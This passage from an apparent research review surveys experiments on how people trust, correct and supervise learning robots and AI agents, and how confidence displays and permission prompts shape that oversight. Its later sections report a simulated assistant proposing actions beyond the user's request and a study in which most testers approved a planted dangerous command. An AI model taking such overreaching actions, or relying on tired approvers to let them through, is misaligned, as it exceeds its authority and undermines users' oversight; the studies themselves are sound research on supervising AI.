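*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes an experiment in which giving feedback lowered people's trust. The 153 participants reviewed 90 images in which they thought a face-detection program had drawn a box around each face it found. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand, so the learning was scripted, and the program didn't report confidence.

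About half the participants corrected the program by deleting wrong boxes and adding missing ones. The researchers told them that the program would learn from these corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The other participants only marked each result as correct or incorrect, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

Every participant saw 18 errors over three rounds of 30 images, but the program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some, fell from 90% to 70% for others and stayed at 80% for the rest. After each round, participants estimated the program's accuracy, and at the end they rated their agreement with three statements about trust, such as "The system performs reliably."

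People who made corrections trusted the program less, by about 0.45 standard deviations, and gave lower estimates of its accuracy than people who only marked results. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected corrections to raise trust when the program improved and lower it otherwise, but they found no evidence that the effect depended on the direction of change. Participants did notice the improvement, as those who saw accuracy rise rated the change about 1.4 standard deviations more favourably than those who saw it stay at 80%.

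Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that making corrections made the errors more memorable, because correcting a wrong result took more work than quickly confirming a correct one. They add that people may have found the work a nuisance.

The two groups may also have expected different things, since only the people making corrections thought that the program was learning from them. An accuracy of 80% may be acceptable in a finished program but disappointing in one that has already had feedback on 60 images. If so, the loss of trust should have been smaller when accuracy rose. Honeycutt and colleagues found no such pattern, but with only about 25 people in each combination of conditions, they could easily have missed it.

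### Why the two results might differ

One obvious difference is how much progress participants could see. Chi and Malle's robot became nearly flawless. Even the improving version of Honeycutt and colleagues' program made three errors in its last 30 images, and the other two versions didn't improve at all. If teachers gain trust partly by taking credit for progress, most of Honeycutt and colleagues' participants had little or nothing to take credit for.

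The work also drew participants' attention to different things. Someone who instructs and evaluates a robot deals with its successes as well as its failures, while someone who corrects boxes works hard only when the program has failed. The tasks may matter too. Almost anyone can spot a face, so a program that misses one looks incompetent, but people may be more patient with a robot that gets a social norm wrong in a hospital.

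Finally, both groups in Chi and Malle's experiment could expect improvement, because the supervisors were overseeing a robot in training, but only one group in the face-detection experiment had a reason to expect it. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by telling everyone that the program was learning and varying only who made the corrections. They could also raise the program's accuracy from perhaps 40% to nearly 100% to see whether more visible progress reverses the effect.

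The difference matters because people may come to correct agents more often than they teach them from scratch. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) expect that as robots spread, people will mostly supervise them and correct their mistakes. If so, the face-detection experiment may be closer to ordinary use, despite its simple task.

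### Teaching, watching or hearing about the training

Tarakli (2025), in *Teachable Robots for Education*, compared four degrees of involvement with a robot that really learned. The robot, a small humanoid called NAO, learned to recognise circles, squares and triangles. Given the name of a shape, it chose one of two shapes, pointed to it and said its choice aloud, but did not report its confidence. A person marked each attempt right or wrong, and the robot adjusted its choices, learning the task in about 15 attempts.

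Of the 143 adults, 35 trained the robot themselves, 33 watched an experimenter train it and 38 only heard that it had learned about shapes. The other 37 heard nothing about its training. Everyone then rated their trust in the robot before playing a card game with it.

In the game, participants worked out the shapes and colours of hidden cards from two rules, which they had seen for 30 seconds and could not look up again. After each answer, the robot gave its own answer, and participants could then change theirs. The robot's answers in this part were scripted to follow the same shape rule as the participants but a different colour rule, so some of its colours were wrong. Participants also rated how confident they were in the robot's answers. All ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

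| Involvement in training | Trust in competence | Emotional trust | Confidence in the robot's shapes | Confidence in its colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the robot | 4.06 | 4.44 | 5.61 | 3.93 |
| Watched the training | 3.95 | 4.39 | 5.57 | 4.18 |
| Heard about the training | 4.02 | 4.11 | 5.33 | 4.32 |
| Heard nothing | 4.24 | 4.57 | 5.91 | 4.42 |

Involvement made no significant difference to any of these ratings. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but might have missed small ones. If anything, people who knew nothing about the training gave the highest ratings. Those who trained the robot felt they had invested more of themselves in it, but they scored only 3.1 out of 7 on that measure.

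People who had seen the robot master its task therefore trusted its competence no more than people who had seen none of its training. Perhaps learning to tell a circle from a square isn't impressive enough to change people's opinion of a robot. The training was also short, and participants had to teach the correct answers, so they could not choose what the robot learned. Tarakli suggests that this is why they felt little control over the robot or ownership of it.

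The robot's performance in the game seems to have mattered much more. In every group, people's confidence in the robot was 1.0 to 1.7 points higher for shapes than for colours, so they evidently noticed which part of the task it did well. Lee and See called this specificity and considered it part of good trust calibration.

It was easier here than it would be in many real tasks, because participants could compare the robot's answers with their own. People who felt surer of their own performance were also more confident in the robot's shapes. Tarakli suggests they may have projected their own ability onto the robot. A simpler explanation is that people who remembered the rule could see the robot was following it.

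### Trust in a robot that forgets

A learning agent can also get worse when training on new material erases what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues studied how this affects trust among 40 students at the University of Waterloo, in Canada. Each student taught a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, over five sessions. The robot actually learned from the sessions, but it did not indicate how confident it was.

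In each session, the student showed the robot five household objects and typed in their names. The student then placed objects on a table and asked the robot to point to one of them. Students could ask about any object they had taught so far and could reteach the ones the robot got wrong.

Half the students had a robot that trained only on the newest objects, so it tended to forget older ones. The other half had a robot designed to avoid this. It converted each image into a list of numbers, grouped similar images of an object and stored the centre of each group. To identify an object, it found the closest stored centres and took a vote among them, much as the calendar agent compares a new invitation with its closest past cases. When it learned a new object, it added centres without changing the old ones.

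The later and larger study by Ayub and colleagues has 60 participants, including 20 whose robot kept every image and retrained on all of them each time. The other two groups have the same sizes as before and nearly the same ages, so they probably consist largely of the same people. The larger study should therefore not count as an independent replication. It gives these approximate accuracies:

| How the robot learned | Session 1 | Session 2 | Sessions 3 to 5 |
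|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the newest objects | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Stored centres for each object | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Retrained on every image | 60% | 60% | 45% |

In the 40-person study, participants taught the robots themselves, but their trust in the robot that forgot was still significantly lower in each later session than in the first. Trust in the robot that stored centres did not change significantly. Averaged over all sessions, trust was 1.9 out of 5 for the robot that forgot and 2.8 for the other. Trust also fell in the larger study when the robot forgot, and participants didn't find the robot very trustworthy, whichever method it used.

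Trust in the second robot stayed about the same even though the robot was learning the whole time. If it could find half of everything it had been taught, it knew two or three objects after the first session and about 12 after the last. But a student who asked for an object had about the same chance of success throughout, so people seem to have judged the robot by how often it succeeded rather than by how much it had learned.

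Ayub and colleagues report that trust in the two robots differed in all five sessions, including the first, when both were right about half the time. Forgetting across sessions can't explain that first difference. With 20 people in each group, the students with the forgetting robot may have been harder to please. The decline in trust within that group is better evidence that forgetting lowers trust than the overall gap between the groups.

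The accuracy students saw also depended on which objects they tested. In later sessions, many students with the forgetting robot tested it more on new objects than on old ones, which made it look about as accurate as the robot that stored centres. Users of other learning agents could make the same mistake by checking only what they have recently taught. Some students also gave several objects the same name, such as "cup", which raised the forgetting robot's accuracy by helping it remember the earlier ones.

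### How much damage one mistake does

*Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors* (Aliasghari, 2021) examined whether teachers overlook a small mistake once a robot has made good progress. First, 173 people rated how serious various errors would be when a robot prepared food. Aliasghari used these ratings to choose small and large errors for an online experiment that gave 139 people the experience of teaching a robot. The errors were therefore planned, and the experiment did not test reported confidence.

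Teachers' opinions of the robots rose as the robots improved. Even a small error after that lowered the teachers' trust significantly, and a large error lowered it more. The size of the drop was related to the teacher's personality.

A teacher can be well calibrated and still lose noticeable trust in a robot after one error. Suppose the teacher starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then sees nine successes in a row. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success on the next attempt is 10/11, or 91%. If that attempt fails, the chance for the following one falls to 10/12, or 83%. To show that teachers overreact, researchers would need to compare their change in trust with a standard like this.

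A failure can also be more informative when the agent is learning. It may show that the latest round of training made the robot worse, or that the robot never learned the task and had been succeeding by luck. But a teacher who knows what caused the mistake and corrects it may reasonably expect the robot not to repeat it.

### Success rate, progress and involvement

Of the three possible influences on trust, the agent's success rate has the best support. Trust fell when the robot forgot and stayed steady when its accuracy was steady. In Tarakli's card game, people also noticed that the robot answered better about shapes than about colours, regardless of who had trained it.

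It is harder to tell whether recent progress affects trust separately from reliability. In most of these experiments, the agent became more reliable as it improved, so trust should have risen even if people cared only about reliability. Honeycutt and colleagues came closest to separating the two, because all their participants saw the same number of errors. Participants noticed whether accuracy was rising or falling, but the researchers detected no effect on their trust.

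If people do judge a changing agent by its average, their trust will lag behind changes in its reliability. Someone who saw accuracy rise from 70% to 90% and someone who saw it fall from 90% to 70% would both estimate it at 80%. If the agent then stayed at its latest level, the first person would undertrust it by 10 points and the second would overtrust it by 10. However, the trust questions were about the system in general, so participants may have been describing the whole session instead of predicting how it would perform next.

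Involvement raised trust in Chi and Malle's experiment, lowered it in Honeycutt and colleagues', and made no clear difference in Tarakli's. The effect probably depends on whether the work makes people notice the agent's progress or its mistakes. This weakens the argument for gradual trust, which assumes that weeks of working with an agent will teach people how good it is. Two people with equally good agents could reach different conclusions because one of them spent more time fixing errors.

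### Learners that show what they expect

In the experiments so far, teachers had to judge the learner by its results. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested a learner that also showed what it expected the teacher to do next and how confident it was. The task was to sort objects into three bins. Objects on the inner ring of the display belonged in the closest bin, and those on the outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. When the teacher picked an object, the learner moved towards the bin it predicted, faster if it was more confident. The object then went into the correct bin, and the learner updated.

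The learning was real. The program considers many possible sets of sorting preferences, each written θ, and assigns each a probability b(θ). After the teacher puts an object at s into a bin, an action a, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ p(a | s, θ) × b(θ)

Here p(a | s, θ) is the chance that a teacher with preferences θ would choose that bin. The program's confidence in its predicted action â is the average of these chances, weighted by the probability of each θ. The learner moves at that fraction of its top speed:

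speed = v_max × Σ_θ p(â | s, θ) × b(θ)

This confidence can mislead. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the learner considers only two rules, "closest bin" and "same shape", and gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. It assumes that a teacher follows the rule 90% of the time and picks each of the other two bins 5% of the time. If the teacher selects an outer-ring object whose closest bin has the wrong shape, the learner's confidence in that incorrect bin is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 82%.

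After seeing the correct bin, the learner raises the probability of "same shape" from 10% to 67%. For the next object of this kind, it predicts the correct bin, but with only 62% confidence. A further example raises that to 88%. The learner's confidence therefore falls just as it starts getting these objects right, so a teacher who went by confidence alone would think it had got worse.

Huang and colleagues tested the display online with 87 people, who taught one learner without it and then another with it. Some taught learners with no initial preference between rules. Others taught learners that started with a strong preference for the closest bin, or that could not take shape into account and so could never learn the outer-ring rule. To measure teachers' understanding, the researchers rescaled each teacher's rating of how well the learner knew a rule to between 0 and 1, then subtracted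 the learner's actual performance. This comes close to a direct measure of trust calibration because it shows whether the teacher overestimated or underestimated the learner.

The display brought teachers' ratings closer to the truth for learners with no initial preference and, for the outer-ring rule, for learners that couldn't take shape into account. It didn't always improve the learner's performance. Learners that began with the wrong preference did better, because teachers saw the problem and chose more outer-ring objects. With learners that couldn't use shape, teachers gave more examples before realising that the rule was impossible to learn, and performance got worse.

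Everyone taught without the display first and with it second, so practice may account for some of the benefit. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who saw the display first would already know how the learner worked when they taught without it. They tried to limit the effect of practice with a trial task and a quiz on the rules.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the predictions rather than the confidence. Participants who taught a learner that always moved at the same speed did not differ significantly from the others in which examples they chose, how many they gave or how well their learner performed at the end. But they tended to overestimate how well the learner knew the outer-ring rule, perhaps because they took its constant speed as a sign of constant confidence.

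The teachers knew the right answers, so they could see whether each prediction was correct and had little need for the learner's reported confidence. Confidence would be more useful to someone who couldn't check the predictions.

Huang and colleagues varied whether the learner showed its confidence, but none of the teaching experiments described here, including theirs, compared equally accurate learners with different levels of confidence. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a teacher would notice that a learner's confidence was rising faster than its success rate. People learned to correct an overconfident AI in the dot experiment, but that AI wasn't changing.

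### Reading confidence from a robot's movements

The display was harder to understand on a physical robot. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 17 students and a PR2, a large two-armed robot that turned its head towards the bin it predicted. They did not explain what the movement meant. Nine students worked out that it showed what the robot expected, while the others thought the robot was watching the object or nodding to show that it had understood. Only those nine had a more accurate idea of what the robot knew, and only the robots they taught performed better. The robot turned its head faster when it was more confident, but almost nobody noticed.

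People can still form an impression of a robot's confidence from its movement without recognising the movement as a signal. In another online experiment, with 167 people, Aliasghari varied a trainee robot's gaze, arm speed and how it paused. These changes affected how confident and proficient the robot appeared.

### When showing uncertainty changes the training

Showing confidence can also change what a teacher tries to achieve. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) had 51 people train an agent to play Tetris as often as they liked for a week. The trainers pressed keys to reward good block placements and punish bad ones. The agent learned to predict these rewards and chose the placements with the highest predicted reward.

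For 19 of the trainers, a bar graph showed the agent's uncertainty about each placement. The agent calculated this from the distances d₁, d₂ and d₃ between the current situation and the three most similar ones for which it had received feedback:

uncertainty = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

If these distances are 4, 5 and 6, the uncertainty is 4.6. Once the trainer responds to the placement, the current situation becomes the closest example, at distance 0, and the other two distances become 4 and 5. The uncertainty then falls to 1.95, whether the trainer rewarded a good move or a bad one.

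Trainers who saw this graph gave about 3.9 times as much feedback as the 16 who saw no graph. Their agents finished with an average of 645 cleared lines per game, compared with 927 for agents whose trainers saw no graph. A third group of 16 saw a graph of the lines cleared in each game, and their agents averaged 1,242. Neither group with a graph differed significantly from the group without one, so the experiment doesn't establish that showing uncertainty made the agents worse, but there was no sign that the extra feedback improved them.

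Li and colleagues suspect that trainers concentrated on shrinking the uncertainty bars instead of improving the agent's play, as in the simulations mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues did not measure trust. A trainer who took shorter bars as evidence of skill would have been mistaken, because the bars showed only how much feedback the agent had received in similar situations. The graph of cleared lines was a more direct way for trainers to check whether the agent was improving.

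## Experiments in which people accept, test or reject proposed actions

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) varied a simulated robot's confidence and its reliability separately, which none of the teaching experiments did. The robot offered to drive itself across a map and reported its confidence before setting off, and people could take the controls at any time. The robot did not learn, but otherwise this is the closest experiment to a user deciding whether to let a confident agent act.

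### A robot that reports its confidence before driving

Each of the 155 participants took a robot through about eight maps, which stayed dark until the robot explored them. The task failed if the robot entered a crater, and debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control, or abort the mission. They began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. This gave them a reason to let the robot drive if they expected it to succeed.

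To calculate its confidence, the robot simulated 100 drives across the map. Each drive gained 100 points for reaching the goal or lost 100 for hitting a crater, and lost 1 point for each move. The program compared the points from drives that ended above zero with the losses from drives that ended below zero. It converted the result into one of five phrases, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence.

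Suppose 60 of the robot's 100 simulated drives reach the goal in 30 moves, for 70 points each, and 40 end in a crater after 20 moves, for −120 each. The 4,200 points gained roughly balance the 4,800 lost, so the robot should report "fair" confidence. The instructions explained "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, but this robot reached the goal in 60% of its simulations, so "fair", like the calendar agent's figure, is not a probability of success.

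Some participants had a robot that gave informed reports, which came from this calculation. Others had one that gave random reports, with phrases the program picked at random. Some robots drove well, while others made a random move about half the time. All participants also completed some maps without reports, and none knew which kind of robot they had.

According to the paper, the simulations used the good driving policy. If this was true for every robot, the informed reports reflected how hard the map was but overstated what the poor driver could do on it. The poor driver would then resemble an agent whose confidence doesn't reflect the agent's own weaknesses. Conlon and colleagues report the effects of driving and reports separately, so we can't tell whether people learned to discount the reports of a robot that kept driving badly.

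To measure reliance, the researchers counted who made the moves:

control share = (robot's moves − person's moves) ÷ (robot's moves + person's moves)

The share is 1 if the robot drives the whole way and −1 if the person does. If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 6, the share is (24 − 6)/30, or 0.6.

People gave the robot significantly less control when it reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence than when it reported "good" or "very good". Conlon and colleagues also saw a tendency to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. They don't give a separate figure for the random reports, so the strength of this tendency is unclear.

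Teams failed less often with informed reports than with none, but good driving made a larger difference. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the values calculated from the published test results are about 0.36 for driving and 0.15 for reports, although the paper gives 0.35 and 0.22. People also aborted more missions when they saw a report, so some avoided failures may have become aborted missions rather than successes. The test didn't include random reports, so it doesn't establish that accurate reports prevent more failures than inaccurate ones.

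Trust depended mainly on the driving. People rated the good driver about one standard deviation higher for reliability and capability. Informed reports did not significantly raise either rating. The analysis seems to have counted every task as a separate rating, although people answered the questionnaire only once per group of tasks, which would make a significant result easier to reach. As in the experiment with city photographs, stated confidence changed what people did without clearly changing how much they said they trusted the AI.

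A summary of the project, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, concludes that reporting competency led to trust "calibrated with the agent's capabilities". This seems too strong, because the reports had no clear effect on trust, and how people controlled the robot depended partly on phrases unrelated to its capabilities.

The control share is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a robot that wanders makes more moves. If a person and a robot each cover 15 squares but the robot needs 30 moves to do it, the share is 0.33, although each did half the journey. The pay scheme could also give people a reason to use an unreliable robot. On a 30-move route that a person could drive safely by hand, manual control would lose 3 points. Letting the robot drive would lose 5 × (1 − p) points on average, where p is its chance of success, so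 it would be the better choice whenever p was above 40%. Conlon and colleagues wondered whether people who still used automatic control after a poor report were biased towards automation, but some of them may have chosen it because they would lose fewer points on average.

Each report described a short task before the task began, and Conlon and colleagues warn that a report could quickly go out of date in longer work. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a later system that recalculates a robot's confidence when something unexpected happens. The paper includes only a proof-of-concept demonstration with a human supervisor, so it doesn't show whether updated reports improve people's decisions.

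### Accepting or revising a partner's moves

In *How do people incorporate advice from artificial agents when making physical judgments?*, Brockbank, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a partner whose ability could change but that reported no confidence. In a video game, 244 people used a paddle to try to catch a ball launched from the edge of a circle. In each of 96 rounds, the partner suggested where to put the paddle. The player accepted or revised the suggestion, then saw whether the paddle caught the ball.

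Following a reliable partner's suggestions would catch the ball about 80% of the time, and following an unreliable partner's about 20%. An improving partner went from 20% to 80% over the game, and a worsening partner went from 80% to 20%. These changes were scripted, so the player's actions didn't affect them.

Players often revised the suggestions, even those of the reliable partner, and did so more as the game went on. They were probably getting better at the game themselves, since catches rose from 56% in the first 12 rounds to 83% in the last 12. But the suggestions still influenced them. When players missed the ideal position, they tended to miss toward the partner's suggestion, even when the partner was unreliable.

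One suggestion in every 12 was a planted error, about 16 degrees from where the ball would land and just far enough to miss. Every partner made the same planted error, so any difference in how players responded had to come from what they had already seen. Players with the reliable partner revised these suggestions less often than players with the unreliable or improving partner, and when they revised them, they moved the paddle less. Players had evidently formed an opinion of their partner's competence and used it to judge each new suggestion.

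Even a well-calibrated player would often accept most of a planted error from a reliable partner, so accepting one does not by itself show overtrust. Suppose a player's own guesses have a standard deviation of 15 degrees. The standard deviation of the suggestions was about 10 degrees for the reliable partner and 48 for the unreliable one. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by 1/(standard deviation)². With the reliable partner, the player's own guess gets a weight of (1/15²) ÷ (1/15² + 1/10²), or 31%. With the unreliable partner, it gets 91%. If the player's guess is 16 degrees from the suggestion, they should move the paddle about 5 degrees away from the suggestion with the reliable partner and 15 with the unreliable one.

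The improving and worsening partners were equally good on average, but players corrected the improving partner's planted errors almost fully, as they did with the unreliable partner, and made smaller corrections with the worsening one. Players may have given more weight to what they saw first, though Brockbank and colleagues say this needs further study.

After the game, players estimated how often they had revised suggestions and how often they would do so in another 96 rounds with the same partner. Players with the worsening partner expected to revise more. Players with the improving partner expected no change, although its suggestions had become four times as likely to succeed. The players' own growing skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could have hidden the effect of the partner's progress by making them want to intervene more, but players whose partners stayed the same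 didn't expect to intervene more. People seem to have adjusted their plans more readily for a decline than for an improvement, which would lead them to undertrust an agent that had learned.

### Uncertainty displays and checking

Players in the ball game could check a suggestion only against their own judgement. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) let people open the links in an answer or search the web before accepting it, so the researchers could directly measure how people tested answers. The 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from the language model GPT-4o-mini. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. The model did not learn during the experiment or propose any actions.

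One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and a second saw a single number for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a number for each. A fourth saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red. In the table, a dash means the rate did not differ significantly from the rate with no uncertainty display.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Opened a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
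|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | – | – | 62% |
| Each argument | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | – | – | 65% |

The diagram reduced checking without increasing agreement. People who saw it were less confident in their own answers, so it didn't simply persuade them that the model was right. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram as a kind of internal check in place of outside sources. That would be risky, because the same model produced both the answer and the diagram's figures, which nobody had calibrated. The size of the drop in checking is uncertain, because another analysis in the paper puts link-opening in this group at only 12% to 20%.

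Shading words to show uncertainty made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Agreement with right answers was 89%, compared with 83% when people saw no uncertainty, and agreement with wrong answers was 57%, compared with 52%. Because half the answers were wrong, the extra correct decisions and extra mistakes nearly cancelled out.

None of the displays changed accuracy significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the missing checks would have prevented mistakes. The questions may have been too hard for a layperson to answer by searching. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

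The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word shading came from token probabilities, the other two displays used the model's self-reported figures, and only one of the three was a diagram. The experiment therefore can't show that the level of detail caused the differences in results, but it does show that adding information about confidence can reduce testing.

### Testing the least confident cases first

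Reported confidence can also help people choose what to test. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues studied this in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (2014) with a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into categories. As the title suggests, often only the user knows the right answer, such as where an email belongs, so only the user can test the program.

Their experiment included learning, reported confidence and a simple kind of proposed action. A classifier sorted messages into four topics after training on 120 examples, and kept learning as people corrected it. One of the program's four versions showed the classifier's confidence in each topic as a small pie chart. The 48 participants, mostly students, had ten minutes with each version to find the classifier's mistakes in a different set of 200 messages. The classifier started out 85% accurate, so each set contained about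 30 mistakes.

One version gave no help. The others highlighted messages to test first: those with the lowest confidence, those least like the training examples, or those with the fewest words useful for telling topics apart.

| Messages highlighted first | Mistakes found (of about 30) | People who found one confident mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | – |
| Lowest confidence | 12.2 | 9 of 24 |
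| Least like the training examples | 10.3 | 11 of 25 |
| Fewest useful words | 10.0 | 19 of 23 |

Testing low-confidence cases nearly doubled the number of mistakes people found. It worked even better in automated experiments without users. One classifier that sorted news stories was wrong only 3.5% of the time, but 63% of the low-confidence cases chosen for testing were mistakes. Its confidence was therefore very useful for finding errors, whether or not it was well calibrated.

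The last column of the table shows the weakness of ordering by confidence. It concerns a short message asking about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, which belonged under religion but which the classifier confidently filed under computers. Ordering by confidence put the message far down the list, and most people with that version missed it. Ordering by useful words put it at the top because it contained none. Each person used a version of the program with a different set of messages, so these counts come from different groups, and one message can't establish which method is best. But in the automated experiments, too, ordering by confidence found almost none of the mistakes that a classifier made with high confidence. Choosing cases unlike the training examples usually found more of these mistakes than random testing did.

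Testing actions in order of increasing confidence can miss failures among the high-confidence ones. The earlier agent reports 90% confidence on 60 actions and 40% on another 40. A user who tests only the 40 low-confidence actions finds 24 of the 30 failures, and the other 6 go ahead untested. If the user also tests ten of the high-confidence actions at random, they have a 68% chance of finding at least one of those 6.

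Asking for human review only when a program is unsure has the same limitation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a program that labels what an agent's tools can do, so that a user can, for example, block all tools that delete things. The program failed to block 14% of the tools that the user's rules should have stopped. Sending its low-confidence labels to the user reduced the failure rate only to 11%, because the program had made most of its mistakes with high confidence.

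Selective testing can also lead users to trust an agent far too little if they judge it by the test results. The user who tests the 40 less confident actions sees only 40% of them succeed, while the agent succeeds on 70% overall. The gap is much larger for the news classifier, which was wrong on 63% of the selected cases but only 3.5% of all cases. Testing low-confidence cases is a good way to find failures, but a fair estimate of how often the agent fails requires a random sample.

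Groce and colleagues did not measure trust in this sense, but they asked people how successful they felt, and ratings were higher with all three kinds of help. Even with the best method, people missed about 18 of the 30 mistakes, so a user who has tested carefully and feels successful may still have found fewer than half of an agent's errors.

### Approving actions that exceed a request

Many assistants show a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve one action before the assistant carries it out. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were needed for what the person had asked and 7 went beyond it. It did not learn or report confidence, and everyone saw the same plain descriptions of its actions.

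One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a language model had decided in advance which actions to allow and which to refer to the person. It referred all 7 actions that went beyond the request. The third group set rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories went ahead automatically.

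| How the assistant got permission | People | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Person's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest excess actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 points lower than that of people who decided every action and 14.5 points lower than that of the second group. Only the 20-point difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

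Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was ready to act. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The approval rates aren't fully comparable, because people who wrote "never" saw no prompts in that category, and those who still saw prompts may have been more willing to approve. But the overall blocking rate, which includes actions blocked by "never" rules, was still the lowest, so this can't explain the whole difference. Perhaps people relaxed because they felt that their rules were protecting them, though Yan notes that the experiment can't identify the reason. All three groups reported high control over the assistant, so their feeling of control was a poor guide to how much they had blocked.

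The group with rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but approved a larger share of the excess actions. This counts against the idea that people would scrutinise each action properly if an agent asked less often, although the groups differed in other ways too.

Many users would welcome some excess actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, even though they hadn't asked for them. At least 84% of people in each group approved that call when the assistant offered to make it. Fewer people let the assistant announce their travels publicly: 21% approved when deciding every action, and 48% when using their own rules. The experiment measures whether people kept the assistant within its instructions, but it doesn't measure overtrust directly because it has no independent standard for which excess actions each person should have wanted.

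Participants were also not assigned fully at random, because after the first 100 submissions Yan recruited extra people only for the group with rules. The original sample showed a similar result, a 25-point difference in blocking, but had only 16 people in that group. Participants also had less reason to be careful than they would with their own accounts, since nobody's money or private messages were at stake.

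### One dangerous command among many prompts

In Yan's experiment, 7 of the 18 actions were excess, so participants met something questionable every few prompts. Many users of coding agents instead face a long series of mostly harmless commands. Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, tested how well people notice a dangerous command in such a series and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

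The company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or refused its commands. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Sampling error on the overall figure is about two percentage points either way, so chance doesn't explain the low rate.

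The decline fits the idea that people stop reading after many harmless prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts out of habit or fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points, not the same person over time. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to plant the command. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline could come from who was still being tested rather than from lost attention.

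We also can't tell from an approval what a tester believed. One person may have read the command and judged it safe, another may have trusted the agent and not read it, and a third may have wanted to finish the job. The announcement doesn't include how often the same testers refused harmless commands, so we can't calculate how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, at least some of them were reacting to the danger.

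The test environment probably made participants less careful. They weren't working on their own projects, and a destructive command would have done them little or no harm. Under the earlier cost rule, someone who loses nothing from an error has no reason to spend time checking. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more attentive than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in routine prompts, but a poor estimate of how often developers would miss them on their own computers.

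The company also had an interest in the result. It chose the measure and the comparison, and it was announcing that an automatic check would replace most permission prompts by default. It reported that this check blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that the new default is better than constant prompts. He points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting malicious instructions. The testers did poorly regardless of how well the automatic check did, but an independent repetition with people's own projects would show how far the result applies to ordinary work.

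People refused about 60% of the questionable actions in one of these experiments and 14% in the other. The tasks and participants were very different, and the dangerous commands should have been easier to reject on principle than a call to an airport. But part of the gap may be because people catch a smaller share of bad actions when those actions are rarer. If so, an improving agent could make its users worse at catching its remaining mistakes. For example, if its bad actions fall from 20 in 100 to 5 in 100 while the share that the user catches falls from 60% to 14%, the number that get through falls from 8 to about 4. That is a drop of only about half, although the agent's error rate has fallen by three-quarters.

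Neither approval study showed people the agent's confidence. A confidence figure in each prompt might help tired users save their attention for doubtful actions, just as confidence figures helped people find the classifier's mistakes. It might also make users approve mistakes even faster when the agent reports high confidence. To separate these effects, researchers would have to plant bad actions with both high and low reported confidence and see which ones people catch after fifty prompts.

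## Usage records and surveys of people who work with deployed agents

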